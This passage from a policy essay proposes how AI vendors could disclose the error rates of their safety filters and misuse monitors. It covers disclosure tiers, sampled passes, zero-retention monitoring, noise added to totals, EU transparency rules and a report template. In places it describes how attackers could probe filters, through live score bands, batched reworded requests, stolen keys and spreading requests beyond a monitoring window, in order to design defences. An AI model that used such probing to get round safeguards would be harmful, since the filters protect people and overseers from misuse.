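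Anthropic's charge for `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` blocks also makes repeated testing more expensive. According to Anthropic's documentation, the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards "at scale", and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* refers to "coordinated attacks".

Each charge is small, so the number of blocks matters. Assume a price of $10 per million input tokens and requests of 2,000 tokens each. An attacker who triggered a million `bio` blocks would pay $20,000, while the auditor's 1,734 blocks would cost about $35. The deployer with 270 wrong `bio` blocks a month would pay about $5. The charge could hinder automated attacks but would hardly affect someone who tried a few dozen careful requests. Honest testing gets expensive mainly when the requests are long. If each one included 200,000 tokens of earlier agent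 work, the same audit would cost nearly $3,500.

Charging for blocks also gives the vendor a small financial reason to tolerate wrong ones. Anthropic limits this problem by charging only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, and says it may change the list as its measurements change. `cyber` blocks are therefore free when they come before any output, although cyberattacks are one of the main things the filters are meant to stop. A more accurate cybersecurity filter would let Anthropic charge attackers without charging so many honest customers for wrong blocks. Unless Anthropic publishes its false positive rates, customers can't check that it charges only in the categories where those rates are lowest.

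An attacker usually has to adapt each request to the last result, whereas an auditor can choose all the requests before starting. A vendor could therefore exempt an identified auditor's registered test from penalties and charges without changing the filter.

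## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

A score returned with every blocked request can help an attacker, but it is much less useful to them two weeks later or as one of thousands in a monthly total. The vendor can also restrict scores to customers whose identity it has checked. For each field, the vendor therefore has to decide whether to disclose it, to whom and how soon.

### The specification

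The table below lists four types of recipient. "Any API user" means anyone with an account, including attackers. A verified deployer is a business whose identity and line of work the vendor has checked. An outside auditor works under a contract that limits what it may copy or publish. The public is everyone else. "Immediate" means with the response or on the same day, "delayed" means at least two weeks later, and "totals" means counts covering a month or longer.

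| Field | Any API user | Verified deployer | Outside auditor | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block, and the model that answered | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | Totals | Users can report mistakes and find another way to do the work |
| Category | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | Totals | It mostly repeats the topic of the request |
| Stage | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | Totals | Users can usually work it out already |
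| Filter version and change notice | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | An attacker can detect a change with one request, but a deployer needs daily tests |
| Where the trigger was (message, system prompt, file or tool result) | No | Immediate | Immediate | No | It helps developers find the problem and attackers only a little |
| Score band | No | Delayed | Immediate | No | It helps reviewers find misses, but live bands would guide an attacker |
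| Exact score, threshold and matched words | No | No | Immediate | No | They show an attacker what to change and how far there is to go |
| Vendor's verdict on a random sample of passes | No | Delayed | Immediate | Totals | The deployer's log can't show misses |
| Detect mode on approved harmless test sets | No | Immediate | Immediate | No | It shows what wrong blocks cost, with little risk |
| Alerts about patterns across requests | No | Immediate | Totals | Totals | A deployer has to stop a stolen key quickly, and an alert to the user would warn the thief |

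The choices for verified deployers are based on the assumption that some deployers will leak what they receive. Suppose a vendor verifies 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its telemetry to a thief or a dishonest employee. On average, ten will lose it each year, and if the leaks are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 23,000. Verified deployers should therefore get only details that would do limited damage in an attacker's hands. They also shouldn't pass the restricted fields on to their own customers, since one of those customers may be an attacker.

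### Categories, versions and change notices

Deployers can track errors by category only if the categories keep the same meaning. When a vendor splits a category or adds one, it should return both the old and new labels for a few months so that deployers can link their old figures to the new ones.

More detailed categories would help deployers tell deliberate blocks from mistakes. Anthropic could mark each `cyber` block as "prohibited use", "high-risk dual use" or "safety margin". The first two labels would reveal little beyond its published list, but an attacker who saw "safety margin" would learn that the request had only just failed. Since a score band would reveal the same thing, the vendor should delay both.

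The version label should appear on every response, including those where the filter allowed the request, because the deployer needs to know how many requests each version screened. The change notice should give the date, the models and categories affected, and whether the vendor changed the rule, the classifier or the threshold. It should also compare the old and new versions on the same requests. For instance, a notice might report that a retrained `cyber` classifier blocks 35 of 10,000 harmless coding requests instead of 60, and that its catch rate on a secret set of harmful requests is within one percentage point of the old classifier's. Customers could then tell that the filter had become more accurate and not just more lenient, which they couldn't tell from Anthropic's August figures for biology.

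If a new version of a filter catches fewer attacks, announcing that immediately would encourage people to attack it. The vendor could reasonably publish the rest of the update notice on the day of release and withhold the catch rate until it has fixed the problem.

### Sampled passes, two weeks late

To help deployers estimate misses, the vendor could send each verified deployer a weekly file of randomly sampled passes. Each line would give the request ID, the score band, the vendor's verdict and a weight, which is the number of passes the request stands for.

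In the earlier example with three score bands, the weights would be 4 just below the threshold, 30 in the middle band and about 617 in the low band. Adding up the weights of the harmful requests gives the same estimate of 156 misses. Anyone who sees a weight of 4 knows that the request scored just below the threshold, so the vendor can't release the weights early without also revealing the bands.

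The delay can't be very long either, because reviewers need to read the requests before the deployer deletes its copies. If the deployer deletes them after 30 days, a file that covers requests between 14 and 21 days old leaves at least nine days for the review.

Even a delay of two weeks greatly slows an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the last result. Suppose an attacker needs 20 rounds of rewording to get a request past the filter. With live scores and one attempt a minute, that takes 20 minutes. With the weekly file, each round takes 14 to 21 days, so the search lasts nine to fourteen months, and the filter will probably have changed by then.

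However, an attacker can send 1,000 versions at once and study the results when the file arrives. The file would include a quarter of the versions that scored just below the threshold. The vendor can reduce this risk by treating near-identical requests as a single entry, weighted to represent the whole group. It should also stop sending the file if an account's requests start to look like probing.

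The attacker learns less from the verdicts than from the bands. Someone who sent a forbidden request and got an answer already knows that the filter missed it. They mainly learn from a "harmful" verdict that the vendor has noticed, which may prompt them to switch techniques sooner.

The main weakness for the deployer is that the vendor grades its own filter. The deployer's reviewers should therefore label the requests before they see the vendor's verdicts, and then look at the disagreements. Labeling is also a lot of work for the vendor. If 1,000 verified deployers each got 1,000 verdicts a month, the vendor would need a million labels a month, and AI models would have to produce most of them. The file would then need to include a figure for how well those models agree with experts.

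### Detect mode on harmless test sets

A vendor can't safely offer detect mode on live traffic for a filter against severe misuse, because the model would then answer every forbidden request. But it could offer it on test sets that it has approved:

1. The deployer registers the exact text of, say, 500 harmless requests, with their files and system prompts.
2. The vendor screens them and removes anything that its policy forbids.
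3. The model answers the requests while the filter records what it would have done. Any change to the registered text turns normal blocking back on.
4. The vendor releases the answers, but first has someone read those that the filter would have stopped.

The model has to write the answers because some filters judge the request and the answer together. Running only the first check would miss every block that happens partway through an answer.

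A deployer can already use an ordinary test to count the harmless requests the filter blocks, and with detect mode it could also see the answers those blocks would have prevented. Suppose the filter would have blocked 40 of the 500 requests. Staff grade the requested model's 40 answers alongside the fallback model's answers to the same requests, without knowing which model wrote which. They accept 34 from the requested model and 28 from the fallback, so blocking would have left the deployer with six fewer acceptable answers. Because both models answer the same requests, this comparison can separate the effect of the weaker model from the difficulty of the blocked tasks, which the Terminal-Bench comparison for Fable 5.1 couldn't do.

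An attacker who got into the program would learn little, because anyone can send harmless requests in the normal way and see which ones the filter blocks. Agents are harder to accommodate because they read different files and write different intermediate steps on each run, so there is no fixed text to register. The vendor could instead approve a task in a closed test environment, but it would have to check much longer records before releasing them.

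### Monitoring with data that the customer holds

Two systems introduced in 2026 already give some deployers information that other API users don't get. Both look for misuse across many requests, which is separate from blocking single requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives OpenAI's example of why this is needed. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or security tools in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to an attack.

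The vendor can see such patterns only if it keeps some record of earlier requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company's 30-day retention rule, introduced in June, applied even to businesses that had arranged zero data retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many of those businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its verified tests on the model, to avoid exposing its private test questions.

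Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer's traffic can stay in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide whether each one reflects real misuse.

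Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on November 25 that the system had entered public beta. Each flag arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers and that the customer can fetch from its storage or through an API. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero retention until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

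OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. If the customer disagrees, it can choose to share the content in an appeal. OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective.

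OpenAI has also produced the technical white paper it promised for September and refers to it in its current data policy. The policy describes a second version for specific customers, in which encrypted content stays on OpenAI's servers and people may review it only if the law requires. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff could then read content that its classifiers flag. Anthropic published a white paper on its June retention rule, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about the new system when Anthropic announced it.

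Both systems would let a deployer measure the precision of the alerts. Suppose a deployer gets 40 alerts in three months, and its reviewers find 10 real cases of misuse, 27 false alarms and 3 undecided cases. The precision is then between 25% and 33%. With OpenAI's alerts, the deployer could also check whether the false alarms are mostly of low severity. Anthropic's alerts require the deployer to find the conversations in its own storage first, so each Safety Case should list the request IDs.

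This precision applies only to the monitoring, not to the filter's blocks.

Neither system tells the deployer what the monitoring missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so customers can't judge whether an attacker could escape notice by spreading requests over a longer period. Withholding the length is defensible, since attackers could use it too. But customers then need other evidence that the monitoring works, and neither company had published an independent audit of its system's design when it announced the system.

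The stored content can help a deployer look for misses itself. If Anthropic's system keeps a full 30 days of traffic in the deployer's storage, the deployer can run its own screener over all of it. According to Convective's description of the setup guide, OpenAI's system saves an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, and the record expires after 30 days. A deployer that wants to search all its traffic with that system has to keep its own copies.

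OpenAI's sample could still become more useful than a full archive. OpenAI's systems already select interactions that no classifier referred. If each came with a verdict and the probability that it was selected, the deployer would have most of the weekly file proposed above, and OpenAI's staff wouldn't have to read any of it.

In both designs, the vendors' staff can't read the flagged conversations, so they can't calculate the precision of their own alerts. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't use the stored content to train its classifiers. OpenAI will see the cases that customers choose to share, but these will probably be mostly alerts that the customers think are wrong. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the open challenges of such systems.

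As a simple remedy, the deployer could send the vendor one word for each alert: "confirmed", "false" or "undecided". The vendor could then calculate precision across all its customers without seeing any content. Some customers might mark an embarrassing case as false, so the estimate would be rough, but it would be far better than having no estimate.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks OpenAI's design is workable and that verification is the hard part. Gogia also says that zero retention shifts the work of investigating alerts to the customer instead of removing it. That work is light at 40 alerts a quarter, but a bank with thousands of alerts would need a team to handle it.

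### Adding noise to totals

An attacker can sometimes use a total to learn whether monitoring caught a particular request. Suppose a vendor tells every account how many of the requests its filter let through were marked as suspicious by monitoring. An attacker opens a new account and sends one disguised request. If the total is 1, the monitoring caught it, and if it is 0, the disguise worked.

The vendor can blur such a total by adding a small random number. In the standard method, called differential privacy, this number often comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is

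(ε/2) × exp(−ε|x|)

for a count that one request can change by at most one. Epsilon (ε) sets the amount of noise, and the average shift is 1/ε. At an epsilon of 1, a single noisy total can move an attacker from even odds to at most e/(1 + e), or 73% confidence, about whether the request was counted.

Noise of this size hardly affects a large count. For the deployer with 1,440 wrong blocks in a month, the published figure would typically be off by one or two, and by more than three only one time in 20. The false positive rate would still be 0.72%.

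The 1,440 figure was actually an estimate from 300 reviewed blocks, each representing six blocks, so the vendor would need six times as much noise to protect a single reviewed block. That noise would change the figure by six on average and by more than 18 one time in 20. It would still be small compared with the sampling error, which was about 80 in either direction.

Noise gives much less protection against an attacker who repeats the test. Someone who sends the same request 50 times moves the total by 50, which is too much to be mistaken for noise. The vendor can prevent this by counting accounts instead of requests, so that each account adds at most one. The epsilons also add up across releases. If the attacker repeats the test in five weekly totals, the limit on the attacker's confidence rises from 73% to more than 99%. A vendor should therefore publish such totals rarely, and only for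 large groups of accounts.

The method also fails for small counts. If a vendor found three misses in a category, the published figure could easily be zero or six. The vendor would have to combine categories or collect data over a longer period.

Noise is only worth adding when it hides something the recipient can't otherwise see, such as a suspicious pass or a miss found in a later review. It can't hide a block that the user has already seen in the response. A vendor might still add noise to published block totals to protect its customers' privacy, for example if a competitor could otherwise work out that a small biotech firm had triggered the biology filter. But it has no such reason to withhold a deployer's own block count or add noise to it, because the deployer can get that count from its log.

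### Verifying who receives the details

Vendors already vet some customers before giving them looser filters, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes. They could use the same checks to decide who receives the restricted fields.

A vendor that trusts a security firm to write exploits with its model could reasonably trust the same firm with delayed score bands from the cybersecurity filter. The vendor shouldn't automatically share the biology filter's score bands too, because the firm has little need for them and they would be more dangerous if they leaked. Vendors should therefore verify customers separately for each category.

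Identity checks establish who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent retained stolen credentials between sessions. A verified account would be an especially attractive target if each response included scores.

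The vendor can limit the damage from a stolen API key by leaving the restricted fields out of the API response. Copies of a key may be stored in several applications and on developers' laptops, and anyone who steals one can read the responses. If the vendor sends the restricted fields to storage that only the deployer's security team can open, the thief needs a second set of credentials. This is another advantage of the way Anthropic delivers Safety Cases. The storage should also log every download so the deployer can tell the vendor what a thief has seen.

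Small deployers may be unable to join such programs. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security describes these customers as a "self-selected group of large buyers". Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI requires prior approval, and customers who want the zero-retention version must set up and control their own storage. A five-person company may have nobody to run the storage or read the alerts.

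Such a company would also learn less from its own data. With 2,000 requests a month and the same block rate as in the earlier example, it would have 18 blocks. If 14 of them were wrong, the share of wrong blocks would be 78%, but the 95% interval would run from 55% to 91%.

The vendor could help by pooling data from similar small deployers. A hundred tutoring services of that size would have about 1,800 blocks between them. The vendor could label 300 of them and publish the result for the group, which anyone could read without passing an identity check. The average might not fit a service that teaches mostly biology, but it would be a better starting point than the service's own 18 blocks.

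For the restricted fields, the vendor should publish its criteria for access, decide applications by a fixed deadline and give reasons when it refuses. A cloud provider that already has the applicant as a customer could verify it. Without these steps, verification could become available mainly to large customers, although a small security consultancy may need the details more than a bank does.

### A smallest acceptable version and a fuller one

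Some of the specification requires no verification and reveals almost nothing new to attackers. Every vendor that imposes a filter should be able to offer at least this much:

- a visible notice of every block, with a stable category, the stage and the model that answered
- a filter version on every response, including passes
- a public notice on the day a filter changes
- a separate notice when a restriction applies to the whole account
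- regular totals of the errors that the vendor finds in its own reviews.

With these, a deployer could estimate its false positive rate, exclude account-level restrictions from that estimate, and attribute a sudden rise to the right cause. It would learn little about the filter's misses beyond the vendor's overall totals.

The fuller version adds the location of the trigger, the weekly file of sampled passes, detect mode on approved test sets and pooled results for small deployers. Customers that use monitoring across requests would also get alerts with request IDs and send back their verdicts. The fuller version would most improve estimates of misses, which a simple random sample can barely narrow down.

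A vendor nervous about the fuller version could start with its cybersecurity filter, because many professionals have a legitimate need in that field and a leaked score band would usually do less harm than one from the biology filter. It could give the bands to a random half of its verified deployers for six months and compare how often attacks get past the filter in each half. Successful attacks may be too rare to give a clear answer, but the comparison would probably reveal a large increase, and the vendor could then stop sending the bands the same day.

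## Publishing error rates in transparency reports

Readers of a published error rate can't see the vendor's logs or samples, so they have to rely on the accompanying description to interpret it. In 2026, Anthropic published several headline figures about its filters. None of them is a false positive or false negative rate for customers' traffic, although people have read some of them that way.

### What Anthropic's figures count

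| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Compared with | Misses on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (Fable 5, June 2026) | Sessions with any block, right or wrong | All sessions | Not given |
| About 85% fewer (biology filter, August 2026) | Biology fallbacks | The filter before the update | Not given |
| 60% fewer (Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | The previous safeguards on Fable 5 | Not given |
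| 0.38 percentage points (research paper, 2025) | Extra refusals after adding the filters | The same model without them | Not given |
| 0.05% (research paper, 2026) | Everything the filter flagged, right or wrong | All the traffic it checked | Not given |

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions contained a wrong block, but this figure is an average over all customers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

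Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing "across our product surfaces". In September, it wrote that the filter fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If both figures are right, fallbacks on other biology questions must also have fallen by about 85%, unless there were very few of them. Yet Anthropic still sends research questions to a weaker model. Perhaps elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks in its tests, but Anthropic didn't give their share in either announcement.

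The 60% figure has the same problem, since the Fable 5.1 announcement uses it for both false positives and interventions. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated only the claim about false positives. Both claims can be true only if correct blocks also fell by about 60% or were rare to begin with. The new rule that allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code might explain such a fall, because blocking those searches used to be correct.

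Such percentages can be combined only if the comparisons behind them used the same kind of traffic. The 60% figure covers only Claude Code sessions. If a later filter made half as many blocks as Fable 5.1's, multiplying the remaining shares (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20) would give an 80% reduction since Fable 5, but that result could be right only if the second comparison also used Claude Code sessions.

The two research papers measured different things, so their figures are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 extra refusals. If the filters caused all 19 and prevented none, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.59 points. Cunningham and colleagues compare their own rate of 0.05% with this increase, which they call a "refusal rate of 0.38%". But the increase leaves out requests that the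 model would have refused anyway, whereas the 0.05% includes them if the filter flagged them. The newer filter also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, not only chemical ones. Both differences make the improvement look smaller than it was. However, the older figure is per conversation and the newer one is per exchange, which could make the improvement look larger because rates per conversation tend to be higher.

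The Fable 5.1 system card comes closer to a proper error report because it covers both kinds of error. Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity filter caught every harmful example in its test set, but the accompanying text doesn't give the size of the set. That result would be consistent with a false negative rate of up to 3% if the set had 100 examples, or up to 0.3% if it had 1,000.

To measure wrong blocks, Anthropic used real traffic, but not a random sample of Fable 5.1's traffic. The defensive coding sessions came from customers of two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The vulnerability-finding examples came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so they excluded any requests the probes did not flag.

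The same document shows that Anthropic can publish error rates in a much better form. Anthropic tested how often the model itself refuses harmless requests, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. On Claude.ai the rate was 0.34%, plus or minus 0.06 percentage points. But Anthropic ran those tests without the production filters, so the results don't measure how often the filters wrongly block requests.

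### How blocks can fall while misses rise

An 85% fall in blocks is good news for customers, but it doesn't show whether the filter still stops what it should. Suppose a biology filter checks 100,000 requests, of which 500 are forbidden. The vendor then replaces it, and blocks fall from 20,000 to 3,000. Here are two filters that would both produce that result:

| | Old filter | New filter A | New filter B |
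|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct blocks | 495 | 495 | 300 |
| Wrong blocks | 19,505 | 2,505 | 2,700 |
| Misses | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 19.6% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| False negative rate | 1% | 1% | 40% |

Filter A is better than the old filter at telling forbidden requests from allowed ones, while filter B misses 40 times as many forbidden requests as the old filter. Customers would hardly notice the difference between A and B, because their false positive rates are almost the same. A vendor could rule out filter B by also publishing the catch rates of the old and new filters on the same set of forbidden requests.

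### What the Digital Services Act requires

Social media platforms in the EU already have to publish error rates. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down these accuracy indicators by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the common reporting template. The template covers accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, along with the method used to calculate them.

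Very large platforms report twice a year, by the end of February and the end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports in the common format covered July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what the eight largest social media platforms filed.

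Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures. It is the share of all decisions that were right:

accuracy = (correct blocks + correct passes) / all decisions.

When harmful items are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how many harmless items the filter correctly passes. The filter in the first worked example had an accuracy of 99.0%. Switching it off would raise that to 99.9%, because 999,000 of the million requests were harmless.

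The three measures are more informative together, because they reveal what kind of content a platform tested. If a platform calculated all three from the same items, the share of those items that broke its rules must be

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The top of the fraction is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The bottom is the number of misses and wrong removals for each violating item. Applying this to the filed figures gives the last column:

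| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
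| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The recall figures for TikTok (94%) and Facebook (52%) can't be compared directly as shares of violating content caught, because they seem to come from very different test sets. TikTok's figures fit a set in which about 96% of items broke the rules, and Facebook's fit one in which about 1% or fewer did. A random sample of TikTok uploads would contain that many violations only if nearly all its videos broke the rules, so TikTok probably tested its systems on content that had already been flagged. In that case, a harmful video that nobody had noticed couldn't count as a miss. Facebook's recall may be lower simply because its test was harder and more realistic.

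Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of items, even allowing for rounding, because 94% precision and 95% recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have measured them on different samples or averaged them separately across countries. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is also hard to interpret alongside its 99.96% for ads. Perhaps YouTube credits its automated systems with only a small part of the content they help to remove.

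The breakdown by language didn't work well either. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content.

### Accuracy without a definition or a target

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the rules let platforms choose what "accuracy" means. They argue that a platform could calculate it from complaints or from a reviewed sample of its decisions, or describe it only in words. They cite earlier research by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, who found platforms using labels such as "automation overturn rate" and "specific accuracy" for measures that weren't equivalent.

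How a vendor defines accuracy can greatly change the figure it reports. In the earlier appeals example, a vendor made 10,000 blocks and reversed 120. If it defined accuracy as the share of blocks that were not reversed, it could report 98.8%, even though the random sample showed that only about 69% of the blocks were correct. A complaint-based figure also rises when the vendor rejects more appeals, and would reach 100% if it rejected all of them.

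Agarwal and colleagues also note that no rule requires platforms to set a target in advance. Without one, a platform can publish almost any error rate without having failed at anything. If it did declare a target, outsiders could sometimes show that it had missed it using only the number of removals and the number reversed on appeal. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those decisions on appeal. The reversals alone are 4.7% of removals, even before counting wrong removals that nobody appealed. The platform would have missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or acts of goodwill.

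This check would rarely work for current AI filters. In the appeals example, customers contested only 200 of the 10,000 blocks. Even if the vendor had reversed all 200, this would have shown only that at least 2% of the blocks were wrong, which could not contradict a target of 20%. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" rather than as a pass. A target is still worth declaring, because a random sample of blocks can test it.

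### What researchers found in the public database

The Act also requires platforms to send the statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. The eight platforms sent about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Outsiders can check whether the database agrees with the platforms' reports, but they can't relabel a sample to find the error rate because the statements don't include the moderated content.

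The European Commission says that the common format makes it easy to compare the number of decisions across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms' numbers don't even match their own. They compared the actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, which should be the same in both places:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its report |
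|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records were also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because it usually acted on the day the content appeared. Platforms must submit statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

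A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong or why. The platforms may have interpreted the categories differently or counted over different periods. But without the second record, nobody outside the companies would have known there was a problem.

Deployers already have their own logs, so AI vendors could make a similar check possible without a public database of blocks. A vendor could send each deployer a monthly count of the blocks on that deployer's requests, by category and filter version. If the vendor counted 1,800 blocks and the deployer logged 1,500, one of them has a fault in its records, and they could find it by comparing request IDs. The comparison wouldn't reveal interventions that the vendor left out of both records, as the hidden limits of June 2026 would have been.

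### What AI laws and vendors' transparency pages cover

The main AI transparency rules require much less detail about filters than the Digital Services Act does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including its safeguards. Neither the act nor the code requires vendors to publish false positive or false negative rates for their filters.

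Both sets of rules give vendors a reason to study misses, since a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. But a vendor could comply fully without telling deployers anything about wrong blocks, because blocking a harmless helpdesk question can't contribute to one.

Vendors' transparency pages don't provide the missing error rates. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes classifiers, human review and appeals but gives no error rates. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says the company publishes a system card with each new model family and a risk report every three to six months. System cards are a natural place to publish error rates, but Anthropic also changes its filters between models. It retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June and its biology filter in August, before the Fable 5.1 card appeared in September. Vendors therefore need to publish error rates on a separate schedule,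 perhaps every three months and after any major change to a filter.

### A one-page report template

This is how a vendor might fill in such a report for a cybersecurity filter. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Filter and period | Cybersecurity filter, version 7, July 1 to September 30 |
| Standard | The vendor's published list of June 15. Benign and low-risk requests count as allowed, and high-risk and prohibited ones as forbidden. Reviewers judged single requests, not whole tasks. |
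| Traffic covered | All API requests to one model, excluding account suspensions and turns that went straight to a fallback model |
| Totals | 400 million requests and 400,000 blocks (0.1%) |
| Blocks reviewed | 2,000 chosen at random, of which 1,200 were wrong (60%) |
| False positive rate | 0.060% of allowed requests (95% interval 0.058% to 0.062%) |
| Passes reviewed | 4,000 of the 2 million closest to the threshold, of which 40 were forbidden, and 300,000 of the other 397.6 million, of which none were |
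| False negative rate | 11% of forbidden requests (roughly 8% to 17%) |
| Secret test set | Blocked 1,900 of 2,000 forbidden requests, or 95% (94% to 96%) |
| Reviewers | Two experts for each block and near-threshold pass, with a kappa of 0.8. An AI labeler screened the other passes and recognized 380 of 400 known forbidden requests. |
| By category | Wrongly blocked 0.05% of benign requests and 4% of low-risk ones |
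| By language | Wrongly blocked 0.05% of allowed requests in English and 0.09% in all other languages combined |
| Targets set on June 15 | False positive rate of at most 0.08%: met. False negative rate of at most 10%: unclear. |
| Changes since version 6 | Retrained classifier, same rules. On the same test requests, wrong blocks fell from 30 to 12 of 10,000, and correct blocks rose from 1,890 to 1,900 of 2,000. |

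Readers can check the rates from the counts. Sixty percent of the 400,000 blocks were wrong, so the filter wrongly blocked 240,000 requests, or 0.060% of the nearly 400 million allowed requests. The 40 forbidden requests among 4,000 near-threshold passes imply that the filter missed about 20,000 forbidden requests in total. It correctly blocked 160,000, so its false negative rate is 20,000/180,000, or 11%.

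The template leaves out accuracy, which would be about 99.9% here and would still be above 99.9% if the filter blocked nothing. It includes two measures of misses because they have different uses. The 11% is the estimated share of forbidden requests that the filter misses in ordinary traffic, where many are ambiguous. The 95% is the share it catches in the test set, which vendors can use to compare filter versions. If a vendor published only the 95%, readers might assume that the filter misses 5% of the forbidden requests in ordinary traffic, which is less than half the estimated 11%.

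Vendors should be able to report "unclear" for whether they met a target. The estimated false negative rate is above the 10% target, but the interval includes 10%, so the sample isn't enough to determine whether the vendor met it. If vendors had to choose between "met" and "missed", they would have a reason to keep their samples small and report every doubtful result as "met".

Some groups will have too little data to report separately. The error rate for a language with 12 reviewed blocks would have too wide an interval to mean much, so the vendor should combine languages with few reviewed blocks and name the ones it combined. It could report a separate rate for any language with at least 300 reviewed blocks. If the languages with fewer blocks are a concern, the vendor can review extra blocks from them and weight the results, as with small categories. The vendor should be more careful about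 publishing miss rates for biology filters, because forbidden requests are rarer and a detailed breakdown might show attackers where a filter is weak. One overall miss rate with its upper limit would be enough for the public.

Vendors will sometimes have to correct a report. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a first version from February, and the page gives the release dates of both. An AI vendor should do the same and explain what it changed. If reviewers later found that 200 of the 1,200 blocks counted as wrong were correct, the false positive rate would fall from 0.060% to 0.050%. Without an explanation, customers could mistake the correction for an improvement in the filter.

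## Having the error rates checked by an outside auditor

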